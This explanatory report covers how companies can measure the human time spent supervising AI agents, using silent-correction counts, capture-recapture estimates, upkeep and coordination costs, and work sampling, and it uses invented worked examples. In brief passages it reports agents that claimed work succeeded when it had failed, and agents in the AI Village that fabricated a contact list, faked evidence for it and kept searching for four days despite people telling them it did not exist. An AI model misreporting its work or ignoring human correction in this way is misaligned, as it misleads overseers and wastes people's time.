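Suppose the agent asks a support worker to approve a refund, and its draft message tells the customer the money will arrive in two days when it will take ten. She corrects the message and approves the refund. The system records the approval and the sent message, but not the repair. In the warehouse, a packer sees that the agent entered an old delivery address and changes it in the shipping system, which isn't linked to the agent's log. An engineer finds one of the coding agent's changes so muddled that he deletes it and does the job by hand. The project's history shows an ordinary change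 by an engineer.

Correcting an address takes a minute, but opening a ticket about it might take three. The packer may not know that an agent entered the address, and the support worker probably considers rewriting part of her job. *Hepatitis A surveillance* (Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues, 2018) lists similar reasons why doctors in Catalonia fail to report infections that the law requires them to report. Some don't know about the duty, some don't see why it matters, and some are too busy.

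The share of noticed errors that goes unreported can be very large. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015) audited patient records at two Sydney hospitals for *What are incident reports telling us?* and found 539 prescribing errors that were likely to cause harm. Staff had noticed about 118 of them and filed incident reports on seven. An incident report takes more effort to file than a ticket, so a company's staff may report a larger share, but the company shouldn't assume that they log most of the errors they notice.

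Sociologists call work missing from formal records "invisible work". Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people always see work through indicators, such as a finished object. If the company's indicator is tickets, the support worker's rewriting is invisible until someone compares the agent's draft with the message she sent. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), which is about shop staff and self-checkout machines, cites earlier research showing that the people who patch up automated systems are often those whose tasks the systems were meant to take over. The company should therefore look first among its bookkeepers and support workers, who can fix mistakes without asking anyone.

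Leaving out silent corrections makes the agent seem more accurate and makes it seem to need less repair time. Counting only recorded corrections gives a repair rate of 0.7% across the support agent's 3,000 tickets and a total repair time of 160 minutes. Counting all 50 corrections raises these figures to 1.7% and 400 minutes. The omission also distorts comparisons between teams, because a team that logs carefully will seem to have the worse agent. Of the two hospitals in Sydney, the one with more incident reports had fewer errors at audit.

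The repair work may also fall to a different department from the one that saves time. For example, the support department would report the time saved while the warehouse did the rework. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that average time savings can overstate an organisation's gains if errors pass review and cause rework later.

### Comparing the agent's output with the final version

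The most direct way to find silent corrections is to save the agent's output and compare it with what people ended up using. GitHub's *CorrectionOps* describes this workflow, using the labelling of software issues (bug reports and requests) as an example.

When the agent predicts a label, the workflow saves the prediction, the issue it belongs to, the time and the version of the agent's instructions. If someone later adds or removes a label, a small program forwards the change and notes whether a person or a bot made it. Ordinary code then compares the two records, so nobody has to report a correction. An AI model is used only afterwards, to summarise patterns or propose better instructions. The workflow has to save the prediction straight away because a later edit may overwrite it, and the company can use the version number to check whether an update reduced the corrections.

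For the support agent, the company would save each draft and each message sent. These are harder to compare than labels, which either match or don't. An edit can change fifty commas and correct one wrong refund date, so someone has to read at least a sample of the differences.

A comparison shows the support worker's rewriting but not the packer's new address, which is in another system. It can also miss the engineer's work if nothing connects his code to the change he deleted. It doesn't measure how long the repairs took. Unchanged output isn't necessarily good, either. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) compared the lines that agents had added to 119 documentation files with the lines people later deleted. In 41 files people deleted nothing, which could mean the text was fine or that nobody read it closely.

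### Tracing later edits and reversals

To find the packer's repair, the company has to search other systems for later changes to records the agent touched, such as a new address, a reversed refund or an invoice moved to another account. Most of these changes will not be repairs.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, measured how much a simple search can overcount fixes. They followed 4,505 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had written and open-source projects had accepted. For each one, they searched the same project for later changes, within 30 days, that were labeled "fix" and edited at least one of the same files, ignoring files that change all the time, such as change logs. The search found a candidate fix for 22.9% of the pull requests. People and an AI model then read the candidates to see whether they corrected the specific change the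 agent had made. Only 4.5% of the pull requests had a real fix, about a fifth of the share with a candidate.

The filters can also exclude real repairs, such as when someone fixed the problem in a different file or after two months. Half of the fixes within the 30-day window came in the first week, so a longer window would probably add few more. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's agents may well need fewer fixes.

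A company can use the same procedure without reading every edit. If the search finds 200 later edits to the support agent's records in a week, and 10 of a random sample of 50 are repairs, the estimate is 40 repairs. With a sample that small, the true number could range from about 22 to 66.

Knowing who submitted a fix doesn't reliably show who spent time on it. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agent that made the original change also submitted 70% of the fixes, and people submitted 27%. But somebody may have had to find the fault and describe it to the agent. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives an example from building an app for live-music fans. The agent had redesigned some pages and all 543 automated tests had passed, but on the live site half of a page didn't match the design and some cards didn't respond to clicks. Meiklejohn spent an hour describing the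 faults to the agent in five separate messages. It took five more pull requests to deliver the feature, but the code history alone wouldn't show the hour he spent supervising.

### Repairs, taste and new information

Once the company has a list of changes, it can count a change as a repair if the agent's output was wrong, or broke an instruction, given the information the agent could have looked up when it finished. Updating a customer's address is a repair if the customer's email already contained the new address and the agent used the old one, but not if the customer moved house a week later. Replacing "Hello" with "Hi" is a matter of taste unless the company has told the agent how to greet people.

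Two people should apply the rule to the same sample to check that it is clear enough. In the study of code fixes, the two annotators agreed on 45 of 50 cases when separating direct fixes from everything else.

Taste can account for a substantial share of the changes people make to an agent's work. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what code goes into an open-source project, to judge patches without knowing who had written them. The patches included 47 written by humans that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these the second time. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

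The support team could try something similar by mixing replies from experienced colleagues with the agent's, without labels. If people changed ten of 100 human replies and 15 of 100 agent replies, much of the editing would have little to do with the agent. The agent may still have made more than five mistakes, because some of the edits to the colleagues' replies may have fixed real errors too. Edits made for taste still take time, but that time won't fall if the agent becomes more accurate, so the company should report it separately.

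Correct output can still create work for people. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers for a South Korean ride-pooling service in which software assigns passengers and routes. When the software sent a car on a detour to collect someone else, the driver apologised to the passengers already on board, made up an explanation or took a shortcut. The system was supposed to choose the detour, so by the rule above none of this is a repair. Nor would it be a repair if the support agent rightly refused a refund and a person then spent ten minutes calming the customer. The company may want to count those minutes separately from silent corrections.

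### Asking people and watching them work

Short diaries can capture repairs that no system records. For one week, support workers could note the ticket number, the fault and the minutes spent for each repair, including those they would never otherwise log. However, people forget small repairs, and they can't attribute a repair to the agent if they don't know it was involved. A diary may also cover only what its author finds striking. Meiklejohn keeps a table of "notable" failures, with 22 entries in one week and 34 in the next. In about half of them, the agent had reported that something worked when it didn't. The table counts incidents, so it doesn't show how much time he spent on the failures.

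Observation depends less on memory. An observer picks tickets at random and follows each one from the agent's answer until the case is closed, including any work in other departments. But repairs are rare. With 50 repairs in 3,000 tickets, an observer who follows 100 tickets will find one or two on average and has a 19% chance of finding none. Following 600 would turn up about ten. The observer also misses any repair that happens after the case closes, and people may work more carefully, or log more, when someone is watching.

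Staff who receive an agent's work can report repairs that the agent's users never hear about. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) analysed an anonymous survey at the software company JetBrains. Of the 299 people who answered the relevant question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Among team leads, the share was 73%. The survey also asked people how much time their own AI tools had saved them, and those answers didn't include the time their colleagues lost.

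These 1.6 hours don't measure silent corrections, because they may include reading as well as repairing, the material may have come from a chatbot, and some of the suspicions may have been wrong. The company would get a better figure by asking warehouse staff about particular records, for example how many addresses from the support system they had to change last week. The staff still can't report errors they didn't notice.

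### Estimating the repairs that every method missed

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the total number of repairs from two incomplete lists. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of a later catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Over two weeks, the support agent's log contains 40 repairs. An observer who hasn't seen the log follows the same tickets and notes 50, missing some because several people work at once. Twenty repairs are on both lists. The log therefore contains 20 of the observer's 50 repairs, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all repairs, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. In general,

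*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of repairs on both. Of the 100 repairs, 60 are not in the log, or 30 a week, which is the figure in the weekly table. The two lists together contain 70 different repairs, so the other 30 are ones that neither the log nor the observer caught.

The simple formula tends to be too high for small samples. Chapman's version, which Carmona and colleagues use for hepatitis cases, corrects for this:

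*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1 = 41 × 51 ÷ 21 − 1 ≈ 99

Its 95% confidence interval is

*N* ± 1.96 × √[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) ÷ ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

which gives about 76 to 121 repairs. After subtracting the 40 in the log, between 18 and 40 repairs a week are silent. The low and high estimates of the weekly total assumed a much wider range for this agent, from 15 to 90.

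The interval covers only random sampling error. Carmona and colleagues list four further conditions. The set of cases must not change between the two counts, it must be possible to tell when both lists contain the same case, every case must have the same chance of being on a list, and the lists must be independent.

Repairs are hard to match in practice if the log identifies them by customer and the observer identifies them by ticket number. If the company overlooks five of the 20 matches, the simple formula gives 40 × 50 ÷ 15 = 133 repairs. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading DNA samples create "ghost" animals that never turn up again and inflate the estimate. Software engineers have long used capture–recapture on the faults that different reviewers find in the same document. An early study applied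 the method to 13 review sessions but couldn't show whether the estimates were right, because nobody knew the true number of faults.

The more serious danger is that both lists over-represent the same conspicuous repairs. Suppose there were 150 repairs, of which 50 were conspicuous, such as correcting a wrong refund, and 100 were minor, such as correcting a wrong date in a message.

| Repairs in two weeks (invented) | True number | In the log | Seen by the observer | On both lists | Estimate |
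|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 50 |
| Minor | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 100 |
| All together | 150 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, which is 50 too few. The log contains 40% of the repairs the observer saw but only 27% of all repairs, because both the log and the observer captured mostly conspicuous ones. Estimating the two kinds separately gives the right answer here, but the minor repairs have only two matches, which is far too few to rely on. For these repairs, Chapman's formula gives 76 with an upper limit of about 136, so the company would have to collect several more weeks of data.

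The hepatitis study shows how much this can matter. Doctors reported 547 cases and laboratories 216, with 105 on both lists, and Chapman's formula gave a total of 1,121. But both systems were more likely to record cases in children, and adding separate estimates for patients under 15 and for older patients gives 1,352, a fifth more. Carmona and colleagues considered their result robust, partly because a model that adjusted for age and other characteristics gave 1,120. They also tested whether the lists were independent, but the test used the formula's estimate of unreported cases, which assumes independence. The test was therefore almost certain to find the lists independent.

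*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out, in discussing Norwegian registers, that independence can't be tested directly with only two lists. The estimate is too low if a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, and too high if it is less likely. The support agent's estimate could be too high if people stopped logging repairs that they had just seen the observer write down. It seems more likely that people and the observer both tended to record the conspicuous repairs, which would make the estimate too low, so the company should treat 99 as a probable minimum. With a third list, for example from the warehouse, the company could check whether any two lists overlap more than expected.

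*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the same method to gaps in the logs of agents' own actions and sets out six conditions for doing so.

### How long the repairs take

The weekly table assumes that silent corrections to support tickets take eight minutes, the same as recorded ones. They could easily be shorter, since people are more likely to log a repair that took half an hour. The observer's list can help check this, because 30 of its 50 repairs are missing from the log. If those 30 took five minutes on average, 29 silent corrections a week would take 145 minutes instead of 232. An engineer who rewrites a whole change without recording it could raise the average instead.

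There is little published evidence on repair time. In August 2025, METR reported testing an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' own developers in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 attempts by hand and found that none was good enough to add to the project without substantial extra work. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to get each one ready.

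Even the four attempts that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair each, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks took people on average. All four included too few tests of their own, and three lacked important documentation. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without carrying out the repairs, and the original developers weren't involved. Both projects also have stricter standards than much ordinary software.

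The 26 minutes are close to the 30 minutes that the weekly table assumes for correcting a code change, but this means little because the model dates from early 2025 and agents are much better now. METR's larger study of March 2026 covered 296 AI-written changes from five models. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have also surpassed. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The study doesn't give repair times, so a company that needs a current figure will have to time its own repairs.

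### Privacy, and what happens when corrections count against people

Most of these methods also record what individual employees do. In GitHub's example, the program that reports a changed label passes on the username of whoever changed it and whether that was a person or a bot. To count repairs, the company only needs to know whether it was a person or a bot, so it can discard the username.

Agarwal and colleagues faced a similar problem when they combined records of engineers' AI use with records of their code. Only one researcher had access to the raw data, and that researcher replaced the names with codes before sharing it. They kept the survey anonymous and published results only for groups, and JetBrains didn't use the data to evaluate individuals. Capture–recapture makes full anonymity harder, since someone has to match the two lists by ticket number, and a ticket number can lead back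 to the person who handled the ticket. The matching is best done by someone outside the team's management, who can delete the numbers afterwards. Group figures can still reveal an individual's data if the group has only one member, such as the only bookkeeper who checks foreign invoices.

A log can also make people look bad unfairly. Sohn and colleagues point out that when a driver leaves the planned route to placate a passenger, the system may record the deviation but not the reason, so the driver can look disobedient. They warn against turning this kind of work into more metrics or surveillance. Similarly, a support worker who changes many of the agent's messages could look slow or stubborn even if she is the only one reading them properly.

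If managers judge people by their corrections, people will change what they log. They may stop recording corrections that count as delays, or log trivial ones if they get credit for catching errors. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar problem with tokens, the units of text by which providers bill for AI use. An employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens, and there were reports of people inflating their usage. These reports, which the researchers call anecdotal, concern AI use rather than corrections, but the incentive is much the same.

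The company can detect some of this by repeating the observation. Suppose support workers log 20 repairs instead of 40, which halves the recorded error rate, while the observer still finds 50, ten of which are in the log. The estimated total is still 20 × 50 ÷ 10 = 100. The log now contains 20% of the observed repairs instead of 40%, so workers are logging less and the agent hasn't improved. This works only if workers don't also hide repairs from the observer. If they hid 40 of the 100 repairs from both the log and the observer, the formula would give about 60, and the company could mistake the drop for an improvement in the agent.

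## What work remains at low volume, and what does each added agent bring?

The company with three agents spends 450 minutes a week on fixed work, however few tasks the agents handle. One reason this work never ends, according to *Managing AI Agents in Production* (Kong, 2025), is that a model stays as it was at release while regulations, products and customers change.

| Fixed work, minutes per week (invented) | Invoice agent | Support agent | Coding agent |
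|---|---|---|---|
| Updating instructions and reference material | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Managing access rights | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Maintaining tests | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| Reading logs | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Retesting after a model change | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Share of a weekly meeting about all agents | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | 120 | 150 | 180 |

Reading logs means looking for rising costs, failed connections or sudden changes in behaviour. Checking whether a particular invoice is right counts as review.

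Most of these jobs recur for every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises giving each agent its own identity, permissions and named owner, so a new agent always brings new access rights to manage. The meeting, however, is shared work, because three people spend half an hour on rules that apply to all the agents. They would still meet if the company had two agents or five.

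Retesting is occasional. Suppose a new model arrives every 12 weeks, and people need three hours to retest the invoice agent, three for the support agent and six for the coding agent. Spread over 12 weeks, those 12 hours come to one hour a week. In general,

*F* = *G* + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *o* ÷ *w*

where *G* is the shared work, each *f* is one agent's own weekly upkeep, and *o* is the time for an occasional job that comes round every *w* weeks. For this company, *F* = 90 + 75 + 105 + 120 + 720 ÷ 12 = 450 minutes.

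Fixed work can grow as an agent gets older. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a maintenance method that adds the cases resolved in each round of upkeep to a pool of tests that later updates must also pass. Computers can run the tests, but a change in tax rules could make many of the expected answers wrong, and someone would have to correct them.

### Fixed time per task

At 2,000 invoices a week, the invoice agent's 120 minutes of fixed work come to less than four seconds per invoice. The rest of its supervision takes about 54 seconds per invoice.

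| Invoices per week | Fixed time per invoice | All supervision per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 200 | 36 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| 5 | 24 minutes | 24.9 minutes |

If a bookkeeper could process an invoice by hand in six minutes, an agent handling fewer than 24 invoices a week would take more time than it saved. The real threshold is probably higher, because the sample needed to estimate an error rate hardly shrinks as volume falls.

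Several little-used agents can therefore take more time to supervise than one busy agent. Suppose the company replaces its invoice agent with ten, one for each department, and each handles 200 invoices a week. Each agent needs 90 minutes of its own upkeep and retesting, so fixed work rises from 120 minutes a week to 930, an extra 13.5 hours. The other supervision stays at 1,790 minutes.

The increase is smaller if the ten agents are copies that share instructions and tests. People then work on these and retest once for all ten, and handle only the access rights and logs separately for each agent, which brings fixed work to 390 minutes. The company may still have a good reason to split the agent, because an agent that can pay only one department's suppliers can do less damage.

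### Finding the hours in existing records

A company can estimate much of its fixed work without timing everything. Suppose it looks back over 26 weeks. The calendar shows the weekly meeting, and the change log shows 52 edits to the invoice agent's instructions. Staff time a few new edits and find that they average 15 minutes, so this work takes 52 × 15 ÷ 26 = 30 minutes a week. Thirteen tickets about passwords and permissions, at 20 minutes each, add 10 minutes a week.

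Reading logs produces no record if the reader finds nothing wrong, so the time spent on it has to be recorded in a diary. A change log can also omit most of the work behind an edit. For example, someone may spend two hours finding out why the agent misreads a date and then change one line.

The measurement period has to be long enough to include occasional work. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports the release history of Zara, an agent that conducts tens of thousands of job interviews a week. Between March and September 2026, three releases changed its behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July, and two of them introduced a new model. Anyone who examined only May and June would have found no releases to test, and anyone who examined only July would have estimated two a month. Another change, in August, moved passwords and other credentials without affecting behaviour, so a count of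 behaviour changes would miss it.

If testing each of Zara's three releases took 40 hours (an invented figure), the work would average under five hours a week. That is half a second per interview at 32,000 interviews a week, the low end of Zara's range. A company with 32 interviews a week would spend almost nine minutes per interview on the same testing.

Published figures are a poor substitute for such records. Kong lists who should adjust an agent's limits, investigate its failures, correct its reference material and write its tests, but gives no hours. Under Shah's allowance of one to three governance hours per agent, this company would need three to nine hours a week. The invented 7.5 hours fall within that range, but so would many other guesses. The allowance is also an assumption until someone measures the work.

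Research on maintenance tools doesn't fill the gap either. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) surveys 54 contributions on maintaining agents. Two of the tools it describes help people trace what went wrong, and their user studies had 12 and 8 participants. The larger study measured how well people diagnosed failures and how demanding they found the work, but not whether the tool changed maintenance in the long run.

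### How agents create work for each other

Coordination work begins when agents share something, such as a customer. The support agent promises a customer a refund, and an hour later the invoice agent sends the same customer a demand for payment. If the refund hasn't reached the accounting system yet, neither agent has made a mistake, but a person still has to apologise and cancel the demand. *Global Coherence* (2026) studies teams of agents that fail even though every agent is right. Varying how the models generated their answers didn't remove the failures, but assigning responsibility for the missing shared information did. The company could do this with a customer record that both agents must check and update. Someone would have to maintain the record, so some coordination work would become fixed work.

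An agent can also act on another's wrong output. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list, and each spent more than eight hours on it before a person stopped them. Only the time people spent correcting the agents counts as supervision.

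Information sometimes gets lost in a handover. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the travel class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with a required field for each detail would have made the booking agent stop and ask for what was missing. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents.

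Such failures are common when agents divide up the work themselves. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on 20 programming tasks. When the agents chose their own tasks, they overwrote each other's files and started work that depended on unfinished parts. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with four when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance. The median completion time was also longer for self-organised teams than for a single agent. No people took part in the runs, so the results show how often agents interfere with each other but not how many minutes a supervisor would need to fix the problems.

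### Links between agents

The example's 180 minutes of coordination come from three links at 60 minutes each: invoices with support, invoices with code, and support with code. If every pair of agents interacts, *n* agents have

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

links. Three agents have three, but ten have 45. If the agents instead connect only to a central coordinator or a shared record, each new agent adds one link.

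| Agents | Hours a week if each has one link to a centre | Hours a week if every pair interacts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 |

Both models give three hours for three agents, so the company can't tell from its present figure which one is right. The choice between them matters a great deal once the company has ten agents.

In most companies, probably only some pairs of agents need coordinating. An agent that screens job applications shares little work with one that books invoices. If only 12 of the 45 pairs among ten agents share customers, files or other work, coordination takes 12 hours a week instead of 45. The company can make a first list of possible links by checking its access rights for records that one agent can change and another can read or change.

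In the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, agents exchanged more messages as teams grew, and more when they organised themselves than when they had assigned tasks. Costs need not rise that steeply. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of up to seven agents, designed to pass work along in sequence, and found that cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In a sequence, each added agent adds only one handover. Neither study measured human time, which could grow faster or slower than the agents' messages and costs.

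### What Gunther's law and Graicunas's count can show

Gunther's law, from computer engineering, describes how adding processors can eventually make a system slower. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gives the output of *N* processors, relative to that of one, as

*C*(*N*) = *N* ÷ [1 + *σ*(*N* − 1) + *κN*(*N* − 1)]

The coefficient *σ* stands for time spent queuing for a shared resource, which for agents could be a bookkeeper who answers all their questions. *κ* stands for the effort of keeping every pair of agents consistent with each other. If *κ* is above zero, output peaks at *N* = √((1 − *σ*) ÷ *κ*) and then falls. Gunther compares the pairwise term to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

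In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a developer who runs four coding agents applies the formula with *σ* = 0.12 and *κ* = 0.032. With these values, four agents would produce 2.29 times as much as one, and eight would produce 2.20 times as much. But the developer chose the value of *κ* and has not measured output with eight agents. If *κ* were half as large, four agents would produce 2.58 times as much as one and eight would produce 2.92 times as much, so going from four to eight would increase output. The agents also work on separate projects, so *κ* here represents the developer's effort of switching between them, not conflicts among the agents.

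The coefficients also change when people reorganise the work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Twenty agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file that only one agent could use at a time. They spent most of their time waiting and produced about as much as two or three agents. If waiting were the only problem, *σ* would be about 0.37, and no number of agents could produce more than 2.7 times as much as one. Cursor then assigned some agents to plan and others to carry out single tasks, and hundreds worked on one project with few conflicts, a result that a curve fitted to the original twenty could not have been used to predict.

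Gunther's law also predicts output, whereas supervision workload is human time. Output could fall because agents wait for each other, even if people spend no more time supervising them. The law is still useful as a warning that ten agents may produce less than ten times as much as one.

A much steeper count comes from a 1933 paper by the management consultant V. A. Graicunas, which Gulick, Urwick and colleagues reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937). Graicunas argued that managers underestimate their task because they count only their relationship with each subordinate. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each alone and with each in the other's presence, and he has to keep in mind what each thinks of the other. That makes six relationships for two people. For *n* subordinates the total is

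*n*(2^(*n* − 1) + *n* − 1)

or 18 for three and 5,210 for ten. Spreading the company's 180 minutes over 18 relationships gives ten minutes each, and at that rate ten agents would need 868 hours of coordination a week. The count is therefore no basis for estimating hours. It covers every combination that could matter, however rarely it does, and much of it rests on people behaving differently in company.

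Graicunas made an exception for routine work in which subordinates have little contact with each other. His example was a British general with six direct subordinates, three of whom led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. This exception fits many agents better than the formula does, and it supports counting only the links that exist.

To choose between the models, the company would have to record which agents each coordination problem involved, what they shared and how many minutes people spent on it. It should group the records by cause. Kaminka and Elmaliach, in *Single Operator, Multiple Robots*, point out that when robots depend on each other, one failing robot can lead several to call for help. Similarly, one wrong customer record could produce five exceptions, and counting them as five problems would exaggerate the number of conflicts.

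Measurements are most informative when the company adds agents. If it goes from three to five while the volume per agent stays about the same, coordination should rise to five hours under the central model and to ten if every pair interacts. Testing Gunther's law would also require measuring the agents' output at several team sizes, because the law has two coefficients to estimate.

### Can a supervising agent take over?

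Another agent could do the coordinating, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared ways of organising agents in 260 configurations. By its measure, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, and agents with a central coordinator 4.4 times. The benefit depended on the task, and every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning in which each step depended on the last. Lin's planning agents also reduced conflicts, but Cursor dropped an "integrator" meant to control quality and resolve conflicts because it caused more bottlenecks than it removed.

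A supervising agent also needs supervision. For example, it might take over 60% of the coordination work, but people might spend a quarter of the time saved on checking and correcting its decisions, plus 150 minutes a week on its upkeep.

| Coordination before (invented) | Time it takes over | Checking and correcting it | Upkeep | Net saving per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links, 180 minutes | 108 | 27 | 150 | −69 minutes |
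| 12 links, 720 minutes | 432 | 108 | 150 | 174 minutes |
| 45 links, 2,700 minutes | 1,620 | 405 | 150 | 1,065 minutes |

With three agents, the company would lose more than an hour a week. It would break even at about five and a half hours of coordination. The new work counts as review, corrections and fixed work, so a company that looked only at *K* would see a saving in every case.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real but very small business, an office shop run by an agent called Claudius. Claudius had been giving away too much, and Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to supervise it. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until people rewrote the instructions. The agents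 still needed a great deal of human help, such as stocking the shelves and getting them out of bad deals with customers. The trial used models from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

Anthropic also found that the chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots, since both ran on the same model. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions months in advance, both agents agreed, and another employee had to tell them that US law forbids such contracts. Using a different model for the supervisor may help, but only partly. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The agents that spent four days looking for the invented contact list also came from more than one company.

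## How is supervision time measured, and what have studies found?

The counts and minutes for the company with three agents are invented. A real company has to measure its own. It can survey people, ask them to keep diaries, read software logs, time the work with a stopwatch, or note what people are doing at random moments, but each method misses something different.

### One hour, recorded in different ways

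Suppose an engineer opens one of the coding agent's changes and reads it for 20 minutes. He takes a 10-minute phone call about a job applicant, leaving the change open on his screen. He then spends 15 minutes rewriting a muddled function that the agent delivered last week, and 15 minutes with a support worker finding out why two agents gave a customer different answers. He has supervised agents for 50 minutes: 20 of review, 15 of silent correction and 15 of coordination.

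The review tool's log shows 30 minutes, which includes the phone call but not the rewriting or the conversation. Logs are the best source for counts because they cover every item and don't depend on anyone's memory, but they measure time poorly because an open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading. The company could stop the clock after five minutes without a click, but this may also exclude time an engineer spends carefully reading a long change.

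Logs can also count the same minute several times. If an engineer has three agents running for an hour, the three sessions add up to three hours. Even when counted correctly, time in a tool differs from supervision time. Anthropic puts the average time users spend in Claude Code at 20 hours a week, but that includes asking for new work as well as checking results, and it would leave out repairs made in another program.

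If surveyed at the end of the week, the engineer would probably remember the conversation but might forget the rewriting, which felt like ordinary programming. Surveys are cheap and can cover departments that have no logs, but the answers depend on memory and on what people think "supervision" includes. A diary filled in the same afternoon relies less on memory, but people tend to skip diaries on their busiest days, which may be when the agents need the most help.

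An observer with a stopwatch would record all 50 minutes correctly. Direct timing is therefore the best source for the mean minutes per item, although the engineer may read more carefully while someone watches him, and the observer has to spend an hour for each hour of work timed. The number of timings the company needs depends on how much the times vary. If the standard deviation of code-review times is half the mean, about 25 reviews are enough to estimate the mean to within 20% with 95% confidence. The invoice exceptions needed 216 timings because their standard deviation was one and a half times the mean.

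### Asking at random moments

*Work sampling* means noting what people are doing at randomly chosen moments. The engineer's phone buzzes, and he picks a label such as "review" or "not about agents". A single answer tells the company very little, but over many moments the share of answers with a given label estimates the share of time. The number of moments needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

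where *p* is the expected share of time and *d* the margin of error at 95% confidence.

Suppose ten people at the company supervise the three agents alongside their other duties, and each works 40 hours a week. If supervision takes 100 of their 400 hours, *p* is 25%. For a margin of five percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.1875 ÷ 0.0025, or 289 moments after rounding up. Over three weeks, that is about two a day for each person. If a quarter of the answers are about agents, the company can estimate the workload at 80 to 120 hours a week.

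The formula assumes that the observations are independent. If all ten phones buzz at once, many answers will be alike, for example because everyone is in the same meeting. With the design effect used earlier for clusters of errors and a *ρ* of 0.1, 29 buzzes, each sent to all ten people, would be equivalent to about 153 independent observations, and the margin would grow to seven points. Drawing separate random times for each person avoids this.

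Unanswered prompts are harder to deal with because they can bias the estimate. Suppose people answer 90% of the prompts that arrive during other work but only 60% of those that arrive while they are supervising an agent. Supervision would then make up 18% of the answers instead of 25%, and the company would estimate 73 hours instead of 100. The company can reduce this bias by letting people answer later, as long as the question is still about what they were doing when the prompt arrived.

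Work sampling also measures small terms poorly. Silent corrections take about eight of the 400 hours, or 2%, so only about six of the 289 answers would mention them. Estimating their share to within half a percentage point would require sampling more than 3,000 moments. Because the method measures shares of time, it can't show whether people handled many short cases or a few long ones.

### Hours of "botsitting"

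*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half in the United States and a quarter each in Britain and Australia. The workers reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", which the report defines as the "largely unrecognized, unbudgeted, and untracked labor of making AI usable". This definition is loaded, because whether an employer budgets for a task doesn't affect how long it takes.

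| Activity in the survey | Hours per week | Nearest part of the supervision workload |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 | Planning, or fixed work if the material is reused |
| Supervising output | 2.2 | Review |
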